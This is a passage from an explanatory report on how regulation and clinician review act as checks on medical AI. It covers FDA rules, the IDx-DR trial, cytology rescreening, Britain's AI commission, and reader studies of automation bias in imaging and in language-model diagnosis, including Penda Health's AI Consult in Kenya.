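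This requirement can be demanding. In one of the FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up after a patient's annual mammogram, using the written report and the medical record. The program does not meet the requirement because the clinician cannot find out which details it considered, whether the developer tested it on separate and representative data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

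Nobody could review a recommendation properly without such information, so the condition is worth having. But a developer can meet it even if no clinician ever opens the explanation. Suppose a doctor with ten minutes for each patient enters a man's symptoms and blood results, and the software proposes one diagnosis with links to supporting studies that would take an hour to read. She glances at the diagnosis, finds it plausible and accepts it without doing the independent review that the software made possible.

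The condition also does not establish that the clinician is able to do the review. In its examples, the FDA writes that the intended user "is expected to have sufficient time and training", but this is the developer's expectation and does not show that the clinician on duty has either. The agency's definition of a health professional covers anyone licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body to provide care, including practical nurses, dentists, social workers and technologists. An explanation written for cardiologists may mean little to some of them. The FDA says developers may need usability testing "in some cases", but even a user who understands how the software works may not recognise a wrong answer. The exemption does not include an equivalent of the European duty to give overseers competence, authority and support.

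W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that current oversight depends too heavily on individual clinicians to review each AI recommendation and use it safely, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). His argument is a good reason not to treat a clinician's review as the only safeguard, but a weaker reason to remove the review, because other safeguards would then have to take its place.

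### What replaced the reviewer in IDx-DR

The FDA accepted such a substitution when it authorised IDx-DR. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the main trial, which the manufacturer ran in ten primary care practices. The practices' own staff, who had never photographed eyes before, took the photographs after four hours of training.

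Professional photographers then took wider and more detailed images of the same patients. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre graded these images by majority vote, without seeing the software's result. Human experts therefore checked IDx-DR, but on a sample of patients and before it went on sale.

Of the 819 patients with usable results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software detected 173 of them, or 87.4%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, or 89.5%. The headline figures, 87.2% for sensitivity and 90.7% for specificity, adjust for the extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes whom the study deliberately recruited. Both exceeded their targets of 85% and 82.5%, although the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below 85%. Another 40 patients had no complete expert grading. If the software had been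 wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

In ordinary use, no reviewer would have been there to catch the 25 missed patients. The FDA's summary relies on other safeguards, which correspond roughly to what a reviewer would have done:

| A reviewer's task | What takes its place |
|---|---|
| Reject a poor photograph | The software checks image quality and withholds a result if the quality is too low. The clinic must then retest or refer the patient |
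| Confirm a positive result | An eye specialist examines the patient |
| Catch a missed case | The patient has another screening test later and attends the usual eye appointments |
| Notice a different disease | The label warns that the software detects only diabetic retinopathy |
| Question an updated version | A protocol sets out which changes require a new submission to the FDA |

Ten of the 33 patients whose photographs the software rejected at the quality check had the disease, so a clinic that treated "no result" as "nothing found" would miss those ten.

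The FDA reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later test gives another chance to find missed cases. A negative result comes with the instruction to rescreen in 12 months, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*. The trial partly supports this argument, since the software detected all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form. However, it missed 3 of the 19 whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina, which can threaten sight.

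The argument also assumes that patients come back. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended, and give this as a reason to offer the test in primary care. The patients who most need the software are therefore the least likely to return after a false all-clear. But many of them might otherwise have had no examination. In earlier studies that used the same grading scale, ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly detected on average only 33%, 34% or 73% of cases, depending on the study, though those studies involved different patients.

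An eye specialist might also have noticed other diseases. Six patients in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag them. The FDA could tolerate this because IDx-DR answers one narrow question about a slowly developing disease, and every patient who tests positive is referred to a specialist. The same safeguards would protect the smoker with a shadow behind his heart much less well. If software cleared his X-ray and nobody looked at it for 12 months, a cancer could become untreatable in that time.

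### The second look at cervical smears

Federal laboratory rules already require a second person to check some diagnostic work. *§ 493.1274 Standard*, which covers the examination of cells under a microscope, requires a technical supervisor to confirm each cervical smear that appears abnormal. The laboratory must also rescreen at least 10% of the cases its staff have read as negative, before reporting those patients' results.

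The laboratory must select cases for rescreening at random from its total caseload, and the selection must include patients judged from the available information to have a higher than average probability of cervical cancer. The rescreener must be a technical supervisor, a general supervisor in cytology, or a cytotechnologist (a specialist in examining cells) with the additional experience that the rules specify.

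A 10% sample protects few patients directly. If a laboratory read 10,000 cases as negative and 20 of them were abnormal, a random tenth would contain about two of the 20. Including high-risk patients should raise that number. But the greater benefit is probably to the laboratory's screening as a whole, because the laboratory must use the rescreening to set each person's workload limit and reassess that limit at least every six months. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and the laboratory may not treat that maximum as a target.

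When a patient has a high-grade lesion or cancer, the rules also require the laboratory to review any normal or negative smears from the previous five years that it still has. This can reveal errors that the random sample missed.

The rules do not require blinding, and a person who rescreens negative slides knows what the first reader concluded, so the rescreening is not a strictly independent review. The rules also predate modern diagnostic AI. Laboratories that use automated screening devices must follow the manufacturer's instructions as well as the other applicable rules.

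Hospitals could still apply the smear rules to the random checks of cleared films that Nash and colleagues suggested. They would add high-risk patients, such as smokers with symptoms, to the random sample, specify who may do the checking, and hold back the results until the checks were finished.

None of these federal rules requires two experts for AI-assisted diagnosis. But states license clinicians and can attach conditions to how they practise, so a US hospital has to check whether its state requires a clinician to review AI output, and whether that duty covers diagnosis or only other uses, such as insurers' decisions about treatment.

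### Britain's unfinished reform

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, set up a National Commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The government has not responded, according to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), so the recommendations do not yet change what a hospital must do.

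The Commission received 761 responses to its call for evidence, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Respondents chose to take part, so the figure may not represent clinicians or patients in general.

Its central criticism was that regulators designed the current approach for products that change little and can be assessed reliably at one point in time. AI products may change quickly and perform differently between hospitals, depending partly on each hospital's staff and procedures, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. This supports stronger system-level oversight, because a reviewer who was adequate when the hospital bought the software may not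 be after an update.

The Royal College of Radiologists, which took part in the Commission's work, lists four main recommendations: faster access to safe and effective AI, continuous monitoring in real use, public access to safety information, and tougher powers to protect patients. It also reports that public support for AI depended on strong safety standards, human oversight and openness about when clinicians use it. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* reports that Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair, said patients want AI to support clinicians rather than replace them.

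The staged authorisations in that article's title are named after the plates that learner drivers display in Britain. They could affect reviewers more than any other proposal. For instance, a regulator might require two readers during a product's first stage and allow one after the hospital has collected enough evidence.

The existing British rule that a human must sign every X-ray report does not require two experts, and none of the four recommendations the RCR lists sets a number of reviewers. A British hospital should also consult current NHS and professional guidance on who must check the output, because a professional body can expect more of its members than the law does.

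## How well one clinician catches AI errors in images

The rules in Europe, the United States and Britain rely on a reviewer to notice when the software is wrong, but none specifies how often the reviewer must succeed. For images, most evidence on how often reviewers catch errors comes from reader studies. In many of these, clinicians find more disease with AI than without it, but they tend to do badly on the cases where the AI is wrong.

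### Following a wrong suggestion

The best-known experiment is the one with the simulated mammography AI. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked radiologists to place each mammogram in a category of BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, less experienced readers rated even fewer mammograms correctly than very experienced ones:

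| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI suggested the wrong category in twelve cases, inexperienced readers still gave the correct one in two or three on average, and very experienced readers in five or six. When the suggestion was right, all the groups scored about 80%. A department that looks only at overall accuracy with a good product could therefore easily conclude that its trainees supervise the software as well as its consultants do. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category, which in a clinic would mean unnecessary tests.

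The study may exaggerate the harm from wrong suggestions because the radiologists never rated the mammograms without AI. Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. The gap between the table's two columns therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones. If very experienced radiologists would have rated 70% of these mammograms correctly without AI, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 25 percentage points, rather than the 37 in the table.

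Some of the errors may also have been harmless. BI-RADS categories 1 and 2 both describe benign findings, so a reader who wrongly chose 2 instead of 1 would still treat the patient the same way. And the readers knew that no patient depended on their answers, and had just seen the product make ten correct suggestions in a row, which encouraged them to trust it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the simulated AI was wrong far more often than products in clinical use, so the study is not a sound basis for estimating how many patients a real product would harm. It is less clear that the high error rate made readers worse at catching each error. Frequent errors gave them many chances to become suspicious, and a radiologist who sees one wrong output a month may be less prepared for it.

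### Cancers the software does not mark

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial product and included the unaided readings that the earlier experiment lacked. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read them again with Lunit, which marks suspicious areas and scores them from 0 to 100. Forty of the cases were cancers, and Lunit missed 14 of them.

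On those 14 cases, the experienced readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% when they read the same cases with AI six weeks later, or from about ten cancers to five or six. They seem to have made errors of omission, taking the lack of an AI prompt as reassurance.

False alarms had the opposite effect. The software also marked 14 normal mammograms, and the readers correctly cleared 39% of these with AI, compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these mammograms, which had two marks with scores of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without AI, but only two did with AI. This may be because a low score next to a mark supports the reader's own impression that the area is not very suspicious.

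Both results could also have arisen because the readers had become more reluctant to recall women by the second round. They always did the unaided round first, and in each case they flagged fewer films with AI than without it. Such a shift, whatever its cause, would have led them to miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms even without automation bias. The eye-tracking data are some evidence against this. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that Taib and colleagues observed changes in the readers' visual search only when the AI was wrong, whereas a general change of habit should have appeared on the other films too. But the differences were small. On the cancers the software missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it. The study is good evidence that experienced readers can miss more when the software misses something, but with ten readers and a test set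 deliberately full of AI errors, it is a poor guide to how much more they miss in ordinary screening.

### Readers in training

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents on 15 fictional breast cases. For each case, the residents read a written description of the findings instead of images, and an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Each resident saw each case only once, with either a sound estimate or a deliberately wrong one that typically differed from it by about 40 percentage points.

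Residents in their first three years chose the right management in 77.3% of cases with a sound estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. In cancer cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Residents in their fourth and fifth years, all of whom had completed a rotation in breast radiology, were barely affected, with overall accuracy falling from 90.7% to 89.3%.

The senior residents look far more resistant to AI errors than the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, who had trained for longer. The most likely reason is that the residents were given written descriptions of the findings. A resident who reads about a mass with typical features of cancer, followed by "AI estimated malignancy risk: 20%", can see that the estimate contradicts the description. On a real image, the reader has to find and interpret the mass first, and the AI can influence that step as well. The study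 therefore shows that training helps people reject a number that contradicts findings they already have, but it cannot show whether training helps them see what the software missed. It was also small, with ten residents in each group, and it included no cases without an AI estimate.

When residents classified a case correctly despite a wrong estimate from the AI, they still followed its management advice in 19.4% of those cases, so a correct classification did not always protect the patient. A hospital that tests its reviewers should therefore record both how they classify the image and what they would do next for the patient.

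### What readers gain when the software is right

The evidence for the benefits is stronger than the evidence for the harms, and includes randomised trials. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes two trials of software that highlights possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. In a trial of 685 patients, doctors using the software found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it. In another trial, of 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1% with the software and 20.3% without it. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed cancer. In a large Swedish breast-screening trial, AI-supported reading also found more cancers than standard double reading.

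Reader studies have found similar results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis in which AI assistance cut reading time by 27% and raised sensitivity by a relative 12%, for example from 75% to 84%. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, readers assessed 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, with and without a commercial AI product. Their average area under the curve (AUC) was higher with AI. AUC measures how well a reader separates diseased from healthy patients across all possible thresholds, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

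According to RSNA, whose journal published the study in 2025, the AI helped radiologists focus more on suspicious areas. This is useful if the AI has marked the right area, but if the cancer is somewhere else, the same focus could cause the misses that Taib and colleagues observed.

The gains may be largest where no radiologist is available. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, sent 20 chest X-rays to 231 doctors in Turkish emergency departments, about half of them general practitioners. Ten showed a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), which was subtle in five. For each X-ray, the doctors first said whether they saw a pneumothorax, then viewed it again with the software's annotation and said whether they would order a CT scan.

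Cırıl and colleagues counted a pneumothorax as captured if the doctor recognised it before seeing the software's annotation or ordered a CT afterwards. On the subtle films, the capture rate rose from 54.8% to 85.0%. Specialists in emergency medicine gained about as much as general practitioners, so the benefit was not limited to inexperienced doctors.

Part of this increase comes from how the study counted unsure readings. The doctors made 1,155 readings of the subtle films. They recognised the pneumothorax in 633, said there was none in 339, and were unsure and wanted a CT in 183. The study did not count these 183 as captures before the doctors saw the annotation, but it did count them if the doctors still wanted the CT afterwards. If a planned CT counts as a capture from the start, the capture rate rises from 71% to 85%, a gain of 14 percentage points instead of 30. The answers were also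 somewhat unreliable, because in 30.2% of all readings a doctor's two responses contradicted each other.

The software was right about every film in the study, so the results cannot show whether doctors would catch an error. They do show that doctors often held to their first impression and rejected correct advice. In 128 of the 339 readings in which a doctor had seen no pneumothorax, a correct alert did not lead to a CT.

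### Why radiologists gain less than they could

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran the most thorough experiment on this problem. They asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays in four conditions: with the image alone, with AI predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The algorithm dates from 2019, but its predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists.

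Access to these predictions did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average, although their estimates moved towards the AI's. Their diagnoses improved when the AI's predictions were highly confident and got worse when they were uncertain. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own view and harmed those who were confident. The clinical history, which the algorithm did not have, improved their diagnoses. A reviewer without the request form therefore lacks the information most likely to reveal an error the software could not avoid.

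Agarwal and colleagues attribute the missing benefit to two mistakes radiologists make when combining evidence. The correct method is to multiply the initial odds of disease by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often a piece of evidence occurs in patients with the disease as in those without it.

Suppose a radiologist reads a film and puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives a result that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. If the result were separate evidence, the odds would become 4 to 4, or 50%. But the AI analysed the same film, and its result may reflect the same hazy patch that worried the radiologist. Among films with such a patch, the result might be only 1.5 times as common in patients with pneumonia. The odds should then be 1.5 to 4, or 27%, and a radiologist who arrives at 50% has counted the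 patch twice.

The other mistake is to give the AI too little weight. If the software has noticed something that the radiologist overlooked, the full ratio of four may be justified, and a radiologist who multiplies by only two will arrive at 33% instead of 50%. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that a person whose only mistake is underweighting the AI is still better off with it than without it, whereas double counting can make people worse off. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment, also found that people underweight AI recommendations when revising their beliefs.

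This is compatible with the evidence of automation bias, since both can be true of the same reader. A reader who always moves halfway from her own view towards the AI's will get only half the benefit when the AI is right, and will still be misled when it is wrong. The mammography experiments isolate the harm from wrong advice, whereas Agarwal and colleagues average over good and bad advice.

They conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence correctly, most patients should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. For a hospital, using the AI alone needs caution. The study scored diagnoses against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test, so an error that the experts shared with the AI would count as a correct answer. Using the AI alone also means that no one checks individual cases.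 Using a radiologist without AI is easier to put into practice, since a department can switch off AI assistance for the kinds of film where its own tests show that readers do better without it.

### How an average gain can hide a loss

Suppose 100 women with breast cancer have mammograms, and the software marks 90 of the cancers and misses 10. The following numbers are invented, except that the row for missed cancers roughly follows the results of Taib and colleagues:

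| | Found by the reader alone | Found by the reader with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 90 cancers the software marks | 72 | 86 |
| 10 cancers the software misses | 7 | 4 |
| All 100 cancers | 79 | 90 |

With AI, the reader's overall sensitivity rises from 79% to 90%, but the reader finds only four of the cancers the software missed, instead of seven. At least three women have a missed cancer that the same radiologist would have found without AI. An evaluation that reports only the bottom row would not show these cases.

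The overall gain also depends on how often the software fails. If it missed a third of the cancers instead of a tenth, and the reader behaved the same way, the benefit would almost disappear. Drift could raise the software's miss rate without the reader noticing. The losses may also fall on one group of patients, such as those with an unusual type of cancer that the software handles badly. A hospital should therefore ask the manufacturer for readers' results on the cases the software got wrong, separately from the average.

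### Disagreement in routine use

Experiments cannot show how radiologists behave after years with the same product. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed 389 radiologists in an American hospital system that introduced software to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. They analysed 117,063 CT scans, some from before the software arrived. When the software detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and displayed an orange alert with a preview of the suspicious area. Otherwise it left the scan in its place and displayed a grey indicator.

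The radiologists agreed with 97% of the negative results and 84% of the positive ones. They rejected 30% of the positive results in the first year but only 12% in the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, or may have stopped checking it so carefully. Patient mortality hardly changed, which is mildly reassuring, but it is too crude a measure to reveal a modest number of missed or wrongly diagnosed clots.

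A rejection rate is hard to interpret without the software's error rate. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite pooled estimates of 88% sensitivity and 86% specificity for AI of this kind. If a product performed at that level and 150 of every 1,000 scans showed a clot, it would flag 132 true clots and 119 false ones. A radiologist who rejected 12% of those flags would be accepting most of the false ones. The product in the study may well be much better than this, in which case 12% could be about right. A hospital can estimate how many flags are false by having experts re-read a sample of the flagged scans without seeing the AI output.

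Individual radiologists also differed widely. Even after five years, some rejected half of the software's positive results while others accepted nearly all of them. Those who examined a moderate share of the alerts, by hovering over them with the cursor, agreed with 91% of positive results, compared with 81% both for those who examined very few and for those who examined the most. A department therefore cannot judge how well someone oversees the AI by agreement rate alone, because a radiologist who ignores the software can have the same rate as one who scrutinises it closely.

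### What changes the rate at which readers catch errors

Experience helps, but it does not reliably predict who will catch an error. The very experienced readers in the mammography experiment did better than the novices but still erred on more than half of the cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong. In the American hospital system, experience was not clearly related to how often radiologists agreed with the AI. Confidence matters too. In interviews for *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (2024), a study of software that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays, clinicians worried that junior colleagues might see an error but not dare to overrule the AI.

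The difficulty of checking the output also matters. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which automation bias grew as verifying the output became more complex. This may be why polyp detection works well, since the doctor can look directly at the highlighted spot. An unmarked cancer is much harder to check for because the doctor has to search the whole image again.

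Whether the advice comes from a machine may matter less. The same paper describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy under either label. Seeing a colleague's wrong conclusion may therefore mislead a second clinician much as seeing the AI's would.

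Changing the display can reduce one kind of error but make another worse. Taib and colleagues want manufacturers to reduce the number of missed cancers, because readers seem able to dismiss false marks. A lower threshold would do this but would also add marks, and their readers took 34 seconds over films with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds over films with none. The researchers therefore also advise against adding marks, so manufacturers would need better algorithms as well as different thresholds.

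Hiding uncertain predictions poses a similar problem. Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest that readers would do better without these predictions, but readers may take a blank screen as reassurance, as they seem to have done with the missed cancers. A display that hides a prediction should at least state that the software has made no assessment.

A hospital can also require readers to record their own view before they see the AI output, which several studies recommend, according to Dusunceli Atman and colleagues. This keeps a record of the reader's own judgment, and should make readers less likely to cut their search short because the AI marked nothing. It might also make them defend their first answer, as some of the emergency doctors may have done when they disregarded a correct alert. Researchers have not settled when it is best to show the output. Gommers, who worked on the eye-tracking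 study of 150 mammograms, told AuntMinnie that her group was comparing software that displays its findings immediately with software that displays them only when the radiologist asks.

According to RSNA, Dratsch has proposed other remedies: showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment tested none of these. Showing a score is not enough by itself, because Lunit displayed scores in the study by Taib and colleagues and readers still overlooked the cancers it had missed.

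The evidence on explanations, such as a heat map of the image areas that influenced the software, is mixed. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports a benefit, but only four radiologists took part, and they judged cropped images that already showed the lesion. *Augmentation or erosion?* argues that many explanations are approximations produced after the prediction, and that different methods can explain the same prediction in contradictory ways. A persuasive explanation may make readers trust the software more without helping them tell when it is wrong. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, cite one study in which explanations made clinicians more confident but no more accurate, and another in which explicit signs of uncertainty helped them decide when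 to trust the AI.

A heat map can expose some false alarms, for instance by highlighting a skin fold instead of a tumour. It is much less useful when the software misses a cancer, because there is no finding to explain and the clinician still has to search the rest of the image.

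## How well clinicians oversee AI that proposes diagnoses in text

A language model's diagnosis is harder to check than a spot that software marks on a scan, which the radiologist can look at. The model may name any disease, including ones the reviewer has rarely seen, and its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. It also depends on facts that somebody typed in, which it may misread or add to. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from clinics in Kenya. The model expanded "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", into "female genital circumcision". In another case, it stated that a patient had no signs of dehydration, although the notes did not mention hydration. Most reviewers would notice the first error because it is absurd, but they would have to go back to the notes or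 the patient to catch the second.

### Doctors with a chatbot and the chatbot alone

The randomised trial in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) started the debate about how well doctors use diagnoses proposed by AI. Fifty physicians in family, internal or emergency medicine, about half still in training, had an hour to work through up to six written case histories. One group could consult GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, as well as their usual reference sources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the scoring covered the diagnoses the physicians proposed, the findings for and against each one, and the next steps.

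Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Its adjusted lead over the physicians without it was 16 points, with a wide confidence interval from 2 to 30.

Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians had written poor prompts, clung to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. The trial also gave physicians access to a chatbot rather than asking them to review its diagnosis, so a physician could ask GPT-4 one narrow question and never see the answer it would have given to the whole case. The trial therefore cannot show how often physicians saw a correct diagnosis and rejected it.

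Physicians gained more from the same model on another task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered questions about managing patients in five vignettes, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those with conventional resources alone.

Newer models have strengthened the evidence that AI can diagnose well without help. In an essay that NDTV republished, Andrew Parsons, a physician who worked on the 2024 trial, describes a study published in *Science* in April 2026. The study tested o1, an OpenAI "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. The model was right on 78% of complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and it outperformed experienced doctors in diagnosing real emergency patients. Testing on real patients provides stronger evidence of the model's ability than vignettes alone. But comparing doctors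 with a model cannot show whether a doctor reviewing its answers would have corrected its mistakes or changed its correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

### When the model is wrong

Some researchers plant errors to see how clinicians respond to wrong advice, as Dusunceli Atman and colleagues did with the risk estimates in their written breast cases. This ensures that there are enough errors to study, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those a model makes on its own.

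Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, counted errors that the AI made by itself. Thirteen family doctors from Madrid's public health service each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases. In randomly selected consultations, an AI assistant listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. In the others, it ran in the background so that the researchers knew what it would have suggested.

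| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis among the doctor's first three | 65% (78 of 120) | 75% (105 of 140) |
| Correct diagnosis in first place | 51% (61 of 120) | 56% (79 of 140) |
| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's, when the AI was wrong | 40% (19 of 47) | 57% (29 of 51) |

The benefit in the first row is statistically significant, but the one in the second is not. The third row measures overreliance. Its 40% figure is for doctors who could not see the AI's suggestion but made the same mistake, so it would be wrong to blame automation bias for all 29 of the matching errors in the AI group. A better estimate of its effect is the difference between the groups, which was 17 percentage points after adjustment (confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8). That interval is compatible with serious overreliance or with none. The shared mistakes are a problem in either case,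 because a reviewer who would have made the AI's error unaided is poorly placed to catch it.

The AI seemed to help most with the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy rose by 44 points, and to do slight harm with the easiest, where it fell by 8. Some of this pattern would appear even if the AI had the same effect on every case. Cusacovich and colleagues defined a case as difficult if the unassisted doctors had done badly on it, and on average only three of them had seen each case. If all three were unlucky, the case counted as hard and the assisted doctors would probably look better by comparison. If all three were right, the assisted doctors could only equal them or do worse. The researchers treat the pattern as a hypothesis, and it does not yet justify switching the assistant off for simple patients.

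The comparison also favoured the AI because doctors in both conditions had to work without the outside references they could have consulted in a real clinic. The researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

### The Nairobi clinics

Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a language model on a much larger scale. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a supervised internship and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. The tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to comment on the officer's notes, and the officer then has to judge whether its criticism is right.

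In the first version, from 2024, officers clicked a button to request comments. Penda's quality team audited 100 cases and rated none of the comments unsafe. The physician panel for the safety review by Agweyu and colleagues later examined 1,469 cases and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). At that rate, the first audit should have found about eight, and it is extremely unlikely to have found none by chance, so the two groups probably applied different standards. Opinions also varied within the panel, since one evaluator contributed 10 of the 37 recommendations classed as major safety concerns. The number of errors found when a hospital audits its own AI is therefore likely to depend on who reviews the cases.

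The officers at least partly adopted 58% of the harmful recommendations, but Agweyu and colleagues calculate that they acted on only 22% of the beneficial ones. Inertia may explain this gap better than a preference for bad advice, because the officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of all cases. The researchers re-examined the major concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already chosen. An officer could follow that kind of harmful advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice usually meant changing the plan.

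Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that it runs whenever a clinical officer finishes a section of the notes. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the officer may open. A red pop-up warns of a serious problem, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. The tool showed a yellow alert advising her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri could test this suggestion herself within a minute, but clinicians can't do that with most diagnoses a model might propose.

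*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the new version of AI Consult. The study used routine records, but Penda had given the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic, which makes the comparison stronger than an ordinary observational one. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a sample of visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

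These figures depend on the raters, whom OpenAI selected. The company also funded the study and co-wrote it. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained a diagnostic error only somewhat more often than chance would predict. Their ratings nonetheless reveal something about the alerts:

| Final colour shown or recorded | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
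|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

Each column uses the tool's colour for that part of the visit. The colours are clearly informative, but a clinician who takes a green tick as proof of a correct diagnosis will be wrong about one time in five. The raters judged that more than half of the diagnoses that stayed red contained no error, so a clinician who overrode a red alert was not necessarily careless.

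At first, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who could not see the alerts. Penda then coached them, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as "peer champions", and told each clinician how they ranked against others. The rate fell to about 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% to 13%. Penda had also sped up the software in the meantime, so coaching may not account for all of the improvement. Clinicians can improve their rank by following a wrong alert, so a hospital that copies the ranking should have experts check a sample of the alerts and give credit for justified refusals.

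Sofi reports in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that two deaths during the study were potentially preventable if clinicians had followed the AI tool's alerts. In one case, they had ignored several red alerts. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm.

### What the Nairobi trial found for patients

Fewer errors in the notes should eventually make patients healthier, but the 2025 study did not clearly show this. After eight days, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians used AI said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) therefore ran a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They counted treatment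 as having failed if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

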